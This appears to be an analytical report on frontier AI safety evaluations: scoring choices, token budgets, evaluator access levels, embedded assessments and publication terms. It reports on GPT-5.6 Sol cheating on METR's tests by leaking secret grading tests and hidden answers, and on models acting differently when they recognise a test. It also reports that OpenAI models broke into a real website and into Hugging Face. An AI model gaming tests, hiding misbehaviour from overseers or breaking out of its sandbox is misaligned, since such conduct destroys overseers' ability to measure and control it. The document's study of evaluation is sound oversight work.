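Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. *β* determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. If a model has a time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model usually finishes much faster.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique on an internet forum, examines the time horizon estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The model had a success rate of almost 60% on tasks that take people one to two hours, but its estimated time horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed everything in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the curve down. That range contained only six samples, mostly from hacking contests. With a few different tasks there, the model might well have had a longer horizon.

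In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. It also removed or repaired some tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models and found that the new figures generally lay within the old confidence intervals. This is reassuring about the measure as a whole, although those intervals were wide.

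A set of tasks can also become too easy. UK AISI has a similar measure for hacking, but only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The institute can tell that the model handles tasks of that length, but not how much further its ability extends. Epoch AI found that easy tests had also hidden Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, because both models scored close to the maximum. A developer that keeps using an old test for comparison can therefore miss a jump in ability.

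Task choice can exaggerate ability too. Developers and evaluators like tasks that a computer can check, since these are easy to score and leave little room for argument, but models are especially good at them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, the models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. An overseer who saw only the coding results might think these models were closer to replacing AI researchers than they are.

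### How long the test runs

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. UK AISI allows 2.5 million when it measures hacking time horizons, but up to 100 million in the simulated networks. It acknowledges that the lower limit understates what models can do, but keeps it to compare models over time, and because recent models succeed so often without it that a horizon becomes impossible to calculate. The limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

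A low token limit reduces scores more on some tests than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on FrontierMath from 1 million tokens to 10 million, scores rose by an average of 11.7 points, give or take 11, on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points, again with a wide margin. A larger budget added only 0.3 points on HealthBench and the same on SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget was already about 16 million tokens. On UK AISI's hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

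Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. A developer that tests every model with the same budget may therefore underestimate what each new model can do by more than it did for the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets.

The obstacle is cost. Their SWE-Bench Pro test had 100 tasks, each run five times with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, so it could use up to 15 billion tokens for one model, and they ran it both with and without feedback. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the computing costs of good security tests were becoming prohibitive.

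Some failures appear only when a model works for longer than the tests last. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how some of the company's staff used a model it had trained for long-running tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited use.

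The time testers have also affects what they find. In theory, the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation take about a day. METR finds that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs. A team with less time has to cut something, and elicitation and review are easier to cut than the runs.

The best-known evidence on how much time developers allow for testing is an April 2025 Financial Times investigation. Eight people who had tested OpenAI's models, some as staff and some as outsiders, told the paper that they had "just days" to test new models (TechBriefly, 2025). They had six months for GPT-4, and testers found some concerning capabilities only after two months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week.

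These witnesses were anonymous, and the reports do not separate the time for OpenAI's own teams from the time for outsiders. Six months may also be the wrong standard now that testers have ready-made tasks and software. But the GPT-4 experience is hard to dismiss, because even well-prepared testers may not find an unfamiliar ability within days. Newer figures, such as those that *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) collects from system cards and METR's reports, mostly concern outside testers. The clearest recent figure for internal work comes from OpenAI's assessment of Astra's cyber ability, which took more than three weeks after the first warning.

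### How the results are scored

Testers have to decide how many attempts a model gets before they count a failure. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with a 10% chance per attempt therefore has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and an 81% chance in sixteen.

Cybersecurity testers differ in how many attempts they give a model, according to a list compiled by Epoch AI. UK AISI, a government institute, reports the average success rate for single attempts. Anthropic allows eight attempts in a test on digital contracts that handle cryptocurrency, and OpenAI allows sixteen in its simulated networks. The two developers have chosen rules that produce higher scores, and therefore more cause for alarm, than UK AISI's. Their rules suit tests of what an attacker could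 do by trying repeatedly without consequences, while a single attempt better represents an attacker whom defenders would notice and block after the first failure.

Cheating creates a harder problem, and METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is the clearest case. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. It then calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways from the same data.

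| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, by the standard method. If cheating counts as success, though, GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

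There are sensible arguments for each treatment. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so METR normally counts the run as a failure. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Dropping the runs avoids guessing what would have happened, but the tasks on which the model cheated are unlikely to be a random sample. For someone worried about hacking, breaking into the test is itself a sign of ability, though not of the ability the task was supposed to measure.

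METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depended too heavily on how well its staff detected cheating and what they did about it. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. When the cheating runs were excluded, several informative long tasks had no data, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The highest figure lies far outside the range the tasks can measure. METR had already warned in May that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, so even the upper end of the lowest interval is doubtful.

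In place of the failed measurement, METR based its risk assessment on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent of OpenAI than a sound measurement would have been.

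Other evaluators face the same problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that AI agents often cheat on automated tests, sometimes after being explicitly told not to. Evaluators must decide how to treat runs in which an agent cheats, and readers need to know what the evaluators decided in order to interpret a score.

### What score counts as alarming

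In the FAR.AI study, changing only the threshold changed the conclusions about the same models. Bowen and colleagues first supposed that 60% accuracy on the chemistry questions was unacceptably high. By that standard, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe to offer with restrictions because it usually refused. They then raised the threshold to 80%. None of the four models now had alarming knowledge, and GPT-4o's weak refusals became a problem to fix before a more capable model arrived. The researchers chose both thresholds for illustration, but when a developer sets its own, the choice has real consequences.

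For a time horizon, the equivalent choice is the required success rate. With *β* = 1 in the formula above, the length of task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time is a quarter of its 50% horizon. UK AISI emphasises the 80% figure for hacking, and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would reach this rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The 80% horizon should matter to a company that wants to rely on a model for routine work, but a criminal who can try again after a failure could do a lot of damage with a model that works half the time.

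Thresholds also turn small errors into opposite verdicts. Suppose that a model's true score on some test is 50 and a developer treats any score of 48 or more as alarming. A perfect test would raise the alarm. A real test has random error, which in this example follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. A single run that the developer fixed in advance then falls below the line with probability

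Φ((48 − 50)/5) = Φ(−0.4) ≈ 0.34

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. So an honest tester with one run misses the danger about a third of the time.

If the developer makes five independent runs and reports only the lowest score, the alarm fails unless all five scores reach the line. The chance of missing the danger is then 1 − (1 − 0.345)⁵, or about 88%. Other ways of reporting the same five runs give very different results.

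| What the developer reports | Chance that the reported score is below the line |
|---|---|
| One run, fixed in advance | 34% |
| Average of five runs | 19% |
| Lowest of five runs | 88% |
| Highest of five runs | 0.5% |

Reporting the highest score has a drawback too. If the true score were 46, a developer that followed this rule would raise a false alarm 88% of the time.

This calculation shows what flexibility permits, and it is not evidence that any developer has picked its lowest score. Five repeats of one real test would also give a developer less room to pick a low score than the example suggests, because they would share many of the same faults. Changing the set-up gives more room, since two options each for the checkpoint, mitigations, elicitation, tasks, run length and scoring make 2⁶ = 64 versions of a test. As GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizons show, changing one of these can shift the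 score far more than random error does.

The bias can arise without any intent to mislead. Tests often contain mistakes, and a team is more likely to look for them when a score is surprisingly bad. If the team in the example reran the test once whenever the first score reached 48, and reported the second score in good faith, it would miss the danger 57% of the time.

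## Which outside evaluators are admitted and what they may examine

Outside evaluators can avoid some of this bias by choosing tasks and scoring rules independently. Before release, however, they can examine only what the developer gives them. The developer decides whom to invite, which version of the model to provide, how much of its inner workings to let them examine, and how long the work may last. It usually also influences what they study. If these limits are tight enough, even honest and competent evaluators may learn very little from a search that finds no danger.

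### Who receives an invitation

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI listed the organisations that had tested its model o3 before release: the American and British government institutes and the private groups METR, Apollo Research (which looks for deception by AI models) and Pattern Labs (which tests models' hacking ability). OpenAI gave evaluators both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, so they could start early and then check their findings.

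The government institutes also depend on the developer's consent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company was among the first to enter voluntary agreements with them. Under such an agreement, a developer can decide for each model what to submit and when.

Developers also influence which subjects outside evaluators examine. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long-running autonomous work, scheming and deception, planning of laboratory experiments, and hacking. The outside teams used their own methods and reached their own conclusions, but the subjects closely follow the risks that OpenAI's safety framework already tracks or lists for research. Tests chosen in this way can correct a company's measurement of a risk, but they are less likely to reveal a risk that the company has overlooked.

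In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas that it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles that it wants them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

Sometimes a developer asks outsiders to review its testing methods, not to test the model themselves. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Anyone can retrain a model with public weights, so OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible and measured the result. METR (2025) reviewed this work and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and gave METR its reasons for rejecting the others. METR considered six of the 17 highly urgent and believes OpenAI at least partially addressed all six.

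Two of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of knowledge about laboratory procedures. METR asked for further checks of the test's reliability. An earlier version had overestimated models' abilities, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. METR also wanted the harmful training to resemble the test more closely, so OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into biology procedures and added these to the training. The review improved the measurement before release, which a later critique could not have done. But OpenAI still ran the tests and decided which advice to take.

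Payment is another possible source of influence. Like METR, the nonprofit Transluce accepts no payment for its current work with OpenAI. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test the next model, and may worry that a harsh report will make permission harder to get. The strength of this effect is hard to measure, because evaluators who softened a report for this reason would be unlikely to admit it.

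### Three levels of access

In a January 2026 paper on outside evaluations, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Each level sets how much of the model evaluators can see and how much information they get about it, such as its training data, internal test results and details of its mitigations.

| Level | View of the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
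| AL1 | Black-box: inputs and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each output | Substantial | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full view of internal activity, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

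AL1, or black-box access, is broader than access to the public product. Evaluators may receive a model without refusal training and with its filters switched off, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.6 Sol. They can then find dangerous abilities, ways around the safeguards and some harmful tendencies, but only those that their prompts happen to bring out. If they also see the chain of thought, they can often tell whether the model refused a task or failed at it.

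AL2 lets evaluators measure some things more precisely because they can see the probability a language model assigns to every possible next token. The model produces text by choosing among these tokens, partly at random. Suppose it answers a multiple-choice question correctly half the time. Asking ten times gives an estimate with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or about 16 percentage points, while an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read off the 50% directly. This works best when the model answers immediately, because otherwise the answer also depends on reasoning that varies between runs. Seeing the probabilities also doesn't correct for a badly chosen set of questions.

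AL3 lets evaluators investigate abilities and tendencies that do not appear in the model's output. They can retrain the model on a few examples to see whether it has an ability that its safety training suppresses. They can check its internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. They can also search for weaknesses systematically by calculating which small changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely.

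Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the level of access to the risk, which is sensible given the cost of deep access. But somebody has to judge the risk before the outside evaluators start. If a developer underestimates a new model's risk, it will offer the level at which evaluators are least likely to correct the mistake. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues believe that their levels correspond to the three standards the code mentions: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes.

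They also think lasting access is important. Developers often replace a model within months, and evaluators who lose access to the old version can't repeat their tests. With stable access, other researchers could check a published score, and a developer would find it harder to report only its best runs.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research argues that black-box tests are becoming less useful for detecting a model that deceives the people who run it, because such a model might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Its *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) supports this with an experiment on o3 that it ran with OpenAI. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and counted its covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed passages in which o3 reasoned about being tested, the rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate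 comparison, when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Editing a model's reasoning could disturb its behaviour in other ways, but both results point in the same direction. They also suggest the error can be large, since the rate nearly doubled in the first comparison. An outsider with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning partway through.

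A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview using probes, which are detectors built from contrasting sets of prompts and applied to the model's internal activity. It found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, and stated awareness at 0.8%. Another Anthropic technique translates internal activity into ordinary language. The translations showed signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model had expressed none. The accuracy of these figures depends on the detection methods, and outsiders cannot check them without access to the model's internal activity.

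Anthropic has suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool whenever a developer uses one. More generally, it proposes that outsiders get the same kinds of access as the company's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo specialises in this sort of testing, so it would benefit from the rule, but the argument for equal access does not depend on who makes it. If a developer's staff do not trust a result until they have suppressed test awareness, an outsider's result obtained without that step should not be trusted much either.

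According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received early versions of the model in late January 2026, shortly before its February release. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. A reader who learned only that Apollo had tested the model and found nothing egregious could easily have mistaken this for a favourable formal assessment.

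### Days instead of weeks

Apollo's decision was partly due to a shortage of time, which evaluators have also faced with other models. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get days instead of weeks. For example, Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That would have been too short for a time-horizon evaluation, which takes METR at least one to two weeks even with its tasks ready in advance.

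The evaluation periods that Charnock and colleagues describe range from less than a week to more than 20 business days. A longer period lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that fail and run them again. It also reduces false alarms, which should appeal to developers, but it takes up more of their staff's time and may delay a release.

Usage limits can weaken a result in much the same way. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 95% for 3,000 runs but only 26% for 300. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 runs cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of almost 1%. If customers start a million conversations a day, that rate could mean nearly 10,000 failures a day.

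Access has varied a lot between models, even at the same company.

| Model | Outside evaluator | What the developer provided |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | Government institutes, METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs | Early checkpoints and launch candidates |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | METR | A chance to review the test methods |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) | Apollo, UK AISI | Less than a week of access |
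| DeepSeek and Qwen models (2025) | METR | Nothing; METR tested them without the companies |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) | Apollo | Early versions shortly before release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, 2026) | METR, SecureBio | Several versions, including some without refusal training |
| Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (2026) | METR | Private reports of incidents, among other things |

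The table mostly reflects what developers and evaluators chose to disclose, so it is a poor basis for ranking the companies. It does show that a claim like "outside experts tested the model" can describe very different amounts of scrutiny.

### Developers' reasons for limits

The strictest limits protect the weights. Training a leading commercial model cost tens of millions of dollars when *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) appeared, and anyone who steals the weights gets the trained model. Governments and companies also increasingly treat the protection of weights as a national security issue. Some developers may therefore have to keep the weights from most of their own staff, and outside evaluators can hardly expect more access than those employees. Evaluators can still do white-box research through a secure connection, which does not require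 a copy of the weights.

Information about safeguards is sensitive because it could help attackers, apart from the risk that know-how reaches a rival. An evaluator who can retrain a model and inspect its filters will learn how to get around them, and the evaluator's report could leak. The theft of METR's access key suggests that this is a practical concern.

Outside tests can also cause harm directly. OpenAI has described one in which its models had to find hidden information by breaking into a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, investigated and found that the model had also obtained credentials and used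 them to operate the site.

The model seems to have exploited a basic weakness in the website after someone else's configuration error. The incident is a good reason to require evaluators to run hacking tests in a secure environment, which developers could provide. It is a weaker reason to exclude outside evaluators, because OpenAI's own agents broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face.

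Developers also have practical constraints, since their staff must set up accounts, negotiate contracts and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact person and standard terms so that neither side has to start again with every model. The foundation Open Philanthropy expects rising security requirements to make access harder, and believes meaningful outside scrutiny will need better technical infrastructure and audit procedures.

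### The promise of employee-like access

The break-in at Hugging Face changed the debate because it happened during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final checkpoint shortly before release could not have caught it. Apollo adds that a misaligned model in internal use could tamper with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, and an evaluator who works inside the company can ask, for example, whether its monitors cover every run. At OpenAI they did not, and a competent evaluator might have discovered this without testing any model.

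In September 2026, leaders of AI companies proposed embedded evaluators as a first step towards controlling the pace of development. Anthropic promised to give them access like an employee's. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly pledged "employee-like access". Apollo welcomed these commitments but warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they might have little effect, because evaluators could lack the necessary access or resources, or managers could ignore their findings when deciding what to build.

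"Employee-like" access is a vague standard because employees of an AI company don't all see the same things. At Anthropic, only a minority may receive the full text of a risk report. A developer could honestly promise a junior engineer's access while its audience imagines a senior safety researcher's. But even a junior engineer can usually talk to colleagues without asking permission and read what they write to one another.

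### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on November 16 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The evaluators may see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment requires.

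| Evaluator | Subject | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, starting in early December |
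| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs through the model's internal activity | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls all four choices credible and the investigations valuable, but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI, so an overseer should probably treat its part as help with OpenAI's internal research. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, although ideally evaluators would not have to turn down an offer from the company they assess.

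METR has considerable freedom, but only within a run that OpenAI selected. The largest run is a natural choice because it probably produces the most capable model, but OpenAI was already monitoring that kind of run most closely before the Hugging Face break-in. METR's assessment may find failures that the existing monitors missed, but it is less suited to finding a dangerous run that OpenAI considers harmless. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed to another assessment, which would examine the monitors themselves.

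Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, its staff will work in OpenAI's offices and study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They will see raw chains of thought, a large number of transcripts and some of OpenAI's unpublished alignment tests, and they can run some of their own tests. OpenAI pays for the computing power and must approve each person Transluce sends, whom it can screen for security problems and conflicts of interest.

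If Transluce wants more access during the six weeks, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report, which matters because Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. These terms give Transluce a reasonable chance of judging whether OpenAI's tests are good, though Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a more complete assessment with OpenAI in early 2027.

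Evaluators' contact with staff is also limited. NPR reports that Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews essential because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

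OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, because staff messages contain trade secrets and personal information unrelated to safety. But an employee with a serious concern may want to talk without the company knowing, which this rule makes almost impossible. Apollo is also not allowed to publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

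OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which may well be true of particular tools. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI has started a programme nobody forced on it, and he hopes it will lead to the access Altman promised, which it does not yet provide.

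### The dispute over Apollo's assessment

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed in public about what Apollo could examine. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that, in Apollo's view, every developer must be able to make before it continues to build more capable models. They are that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that the company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo had planned to check all four in its project with OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

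In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the access the company had initially intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking.

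OpenAI's announcement seems to favour Apollo's reading. For the first stage, it promised selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, along with training data, monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour. That is hard to reconcile with access to part of one model's training. However, the word "selected" allowed OpenAI to decide how much to provide, and Chen's reply was about initial access, which could still expand. Without the contract or a list of what Apollo has received, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reduced the scope or the two sides understood it differently from the start.

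The consequences of a narrow scope are easier to judge. Apollo could use data from part of one model's training to look for rewards that encourage subversion in that part. Finding one would disprove the first claim, but the data could not confirm the claim because the rest of the training would remain unexamined. The third claim concerns everything that models have done in internal use, so Apollo would need records of that use, which no amount of training data could replace. Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess, and that it was less than OpenAI had announced in November.

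According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It took part anyway, after OpenAI agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without such a right, an evaluator with too little access has to choose between withdrawing and publishing a report that looks more thorough than it is. Chen's response suggests that using the right can still strain the relationship on which further access depends.

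OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and it presents outside organisations such as Apollo as an alternative. OpenAI and Apollo were still negotiating on December 5. Apollo has said that its two reports will list the questions it could not assess.

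## What evaluators may publish and what developers may redact

An outside evaluator normally signs a contract before it sees anything confidential, and the contract affects how much of its findings and evidence the public can read. Apollo could disclose the limits on its work at OpenAI because it had negotiated the right to. METR has often worked under stricter terms. It worked under several sets of terms in 2026, so its publications show fairly well what each term does.

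### The usual contract terms

The contract normally starts with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which the evaluator promises to keep the developer's confidential information secret. Few developers would share an unreleased model or a list of internal incidents without one.

An NDA also affects what evaluators say outside the final report. In February 2026, METR described how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. It tells staff not to comment on AI developers based on non-public information, and warns them that they can reveal information by confirming that they do *not* have access to a model or by betting on a public prediction market. These precautions are sensible, and developers would probably share less with an evaluator that lacked them. But they also mean that outsiders can learn nothing from METR's silence,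 because staff should sound the same in public whether or not they have seen something alarming in an unreleased model.

Before publication, the evaluator usually sends the developer a draft. Some developers can only point out errors, while others can insist that the evaluator remove secrets. The strongest right is approval of the whole text, which amounts to a veto. Anthropic had a veto over a METR review of Anthropic's views on misalignment, published in October 2026, but did not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led to minor edits but did not change their conclusions.

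Vetoes can distort the published research as a whole even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 assessments and 20 (20%) reach an alarming conclusion. If developers block half of those 20, the public sees 90 reports, of which 10 (11%) are alarming. Readers could correct for this if evaluators announced every assessment they began, but not if an evaluator softened its draft because it expected a veto.

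A redaction right lets the developer remove particular passages. This is less drastic than a veto, but it can do more harm to an individual report, because a conclusion may stay in the text after the evidence for it has been removed. Readers then cannot check why the evaluator reached that conclusion. The loss is serious if the developer cuts a number the argument depends on, but trivial if it cuts the name of an internal tool.

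Some evaluators also have the right to disclose redactions. Without it, a developer could have a passage removed without readers knowing that the evidence had existed. An evaluator with this right can state whether the developer cut anything and whether the conclusions depend on the missing material. When an evaluator reviews a developer's own report, it needs the full text to judge this. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its pilot report on sabotage risk, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

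A statement about redactions does not cover evidence that the developer never put in the document, so a report can seem more open than it is. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 risk report. But the report's section on automated research relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and the public saw only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the rest.

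METR still criticised the report severely, writing in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. So an evaluator that depends on a developer's cooperation can publish harsh criticism of the developer's work, at least when the fault is in the reasoning and readers can see it for themselves.

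### GPT-5.6 Sol

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR signed a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not judge the conclusions. METR reports that the review did not change the post's conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR could also freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that had become public.

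OpenAI had more legal power than this, since it could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this in a footnote and warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". METR still considered the work an excellent step forward, and it supports trying such evaluations before adding the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

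OpenAI's power covered an important part of METR's argument. The model had cheated so often that METR's main measurement failed, so METR relied partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared. It also drew some reassurance from internal incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to it, in which the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways and OpenAI caught it. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It added that fewer visible incidents in a future model could be more concerning, since the model might have learned to evade detection.

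If the incidents had instead suggested that OpenAI's monitoring was failing, METR's warning would also have depended on non-public information, and OpenAI could have blocked it. The reassuring conclusion is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than if METR had been sure it could publish either conclusion. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have blocked a warning, and the informal understanding makes that less likely. But such an understanding is least dependable when a company has the most to lose, and readers cannot enforce it.

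### The report on four developers

METR obtained better terms when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to the report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

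The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. The companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported the main claims, and METR did not mark these. A reader can reasonably infer that METR saw no hidden evidence that would overturn its conclusions, but not that METR published all the evidence it had.

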